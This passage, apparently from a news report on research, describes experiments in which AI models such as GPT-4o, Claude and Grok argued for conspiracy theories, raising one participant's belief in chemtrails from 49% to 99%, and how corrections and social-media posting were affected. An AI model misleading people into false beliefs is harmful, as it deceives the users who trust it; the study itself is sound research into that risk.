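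Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, researchers told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government used chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. But these corrections came immediately, from the people who had arranged the deception, and a company or campaigner who instructs an assistant to mislead has no reason to correct the false claims.

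The models had much less success getting people to spread the theories. In the final experiment, with the four newer models, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Arguments for a theory produced small increases in supportive posts, of about 9 points for Claude and Grok. These increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.
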